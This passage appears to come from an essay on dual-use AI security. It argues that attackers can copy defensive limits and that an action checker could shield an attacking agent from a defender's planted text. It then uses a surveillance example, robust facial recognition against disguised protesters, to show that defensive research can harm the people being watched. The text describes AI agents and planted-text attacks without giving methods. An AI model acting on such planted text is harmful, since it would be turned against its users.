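Attackers can copy the idea behind a limit, as Strix's isolated tools show. A published checker like AgentVisor might protect an attack agent from a defender's planted text, because it tests whether an action serves the user, who here is the attacker. But attackers have to set up and pay for these protections themselves. They also can't limit their agents as tightly. A hospital knows in advance most of what its assistant should do, but an intruder's agent has to explore unfamiliar machines and read whatever it finds there.

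### When the defender is the one watching

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) points out that robust surveillance systems can harm the people they watch. Suppose a government uses cameras to identify people at a protest, and 1,000 of them wear disguises. If a disguise fools the system half the time, the government identifies 500 of them. If better training means a disguise works only one time in 20, the government identifies 950.

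This investment favors defense by the cost test, because the government runs the facial recognition system and the protesters are trying to defeat it. The training methods may be the same ones that make a malware detector hard to fool, and a researcher who publishes them for hospitals can't stop the police from using them. A hospital's rules about where its AI assistant may send records don't carry that risk, because they don't help a camera recognize a face.
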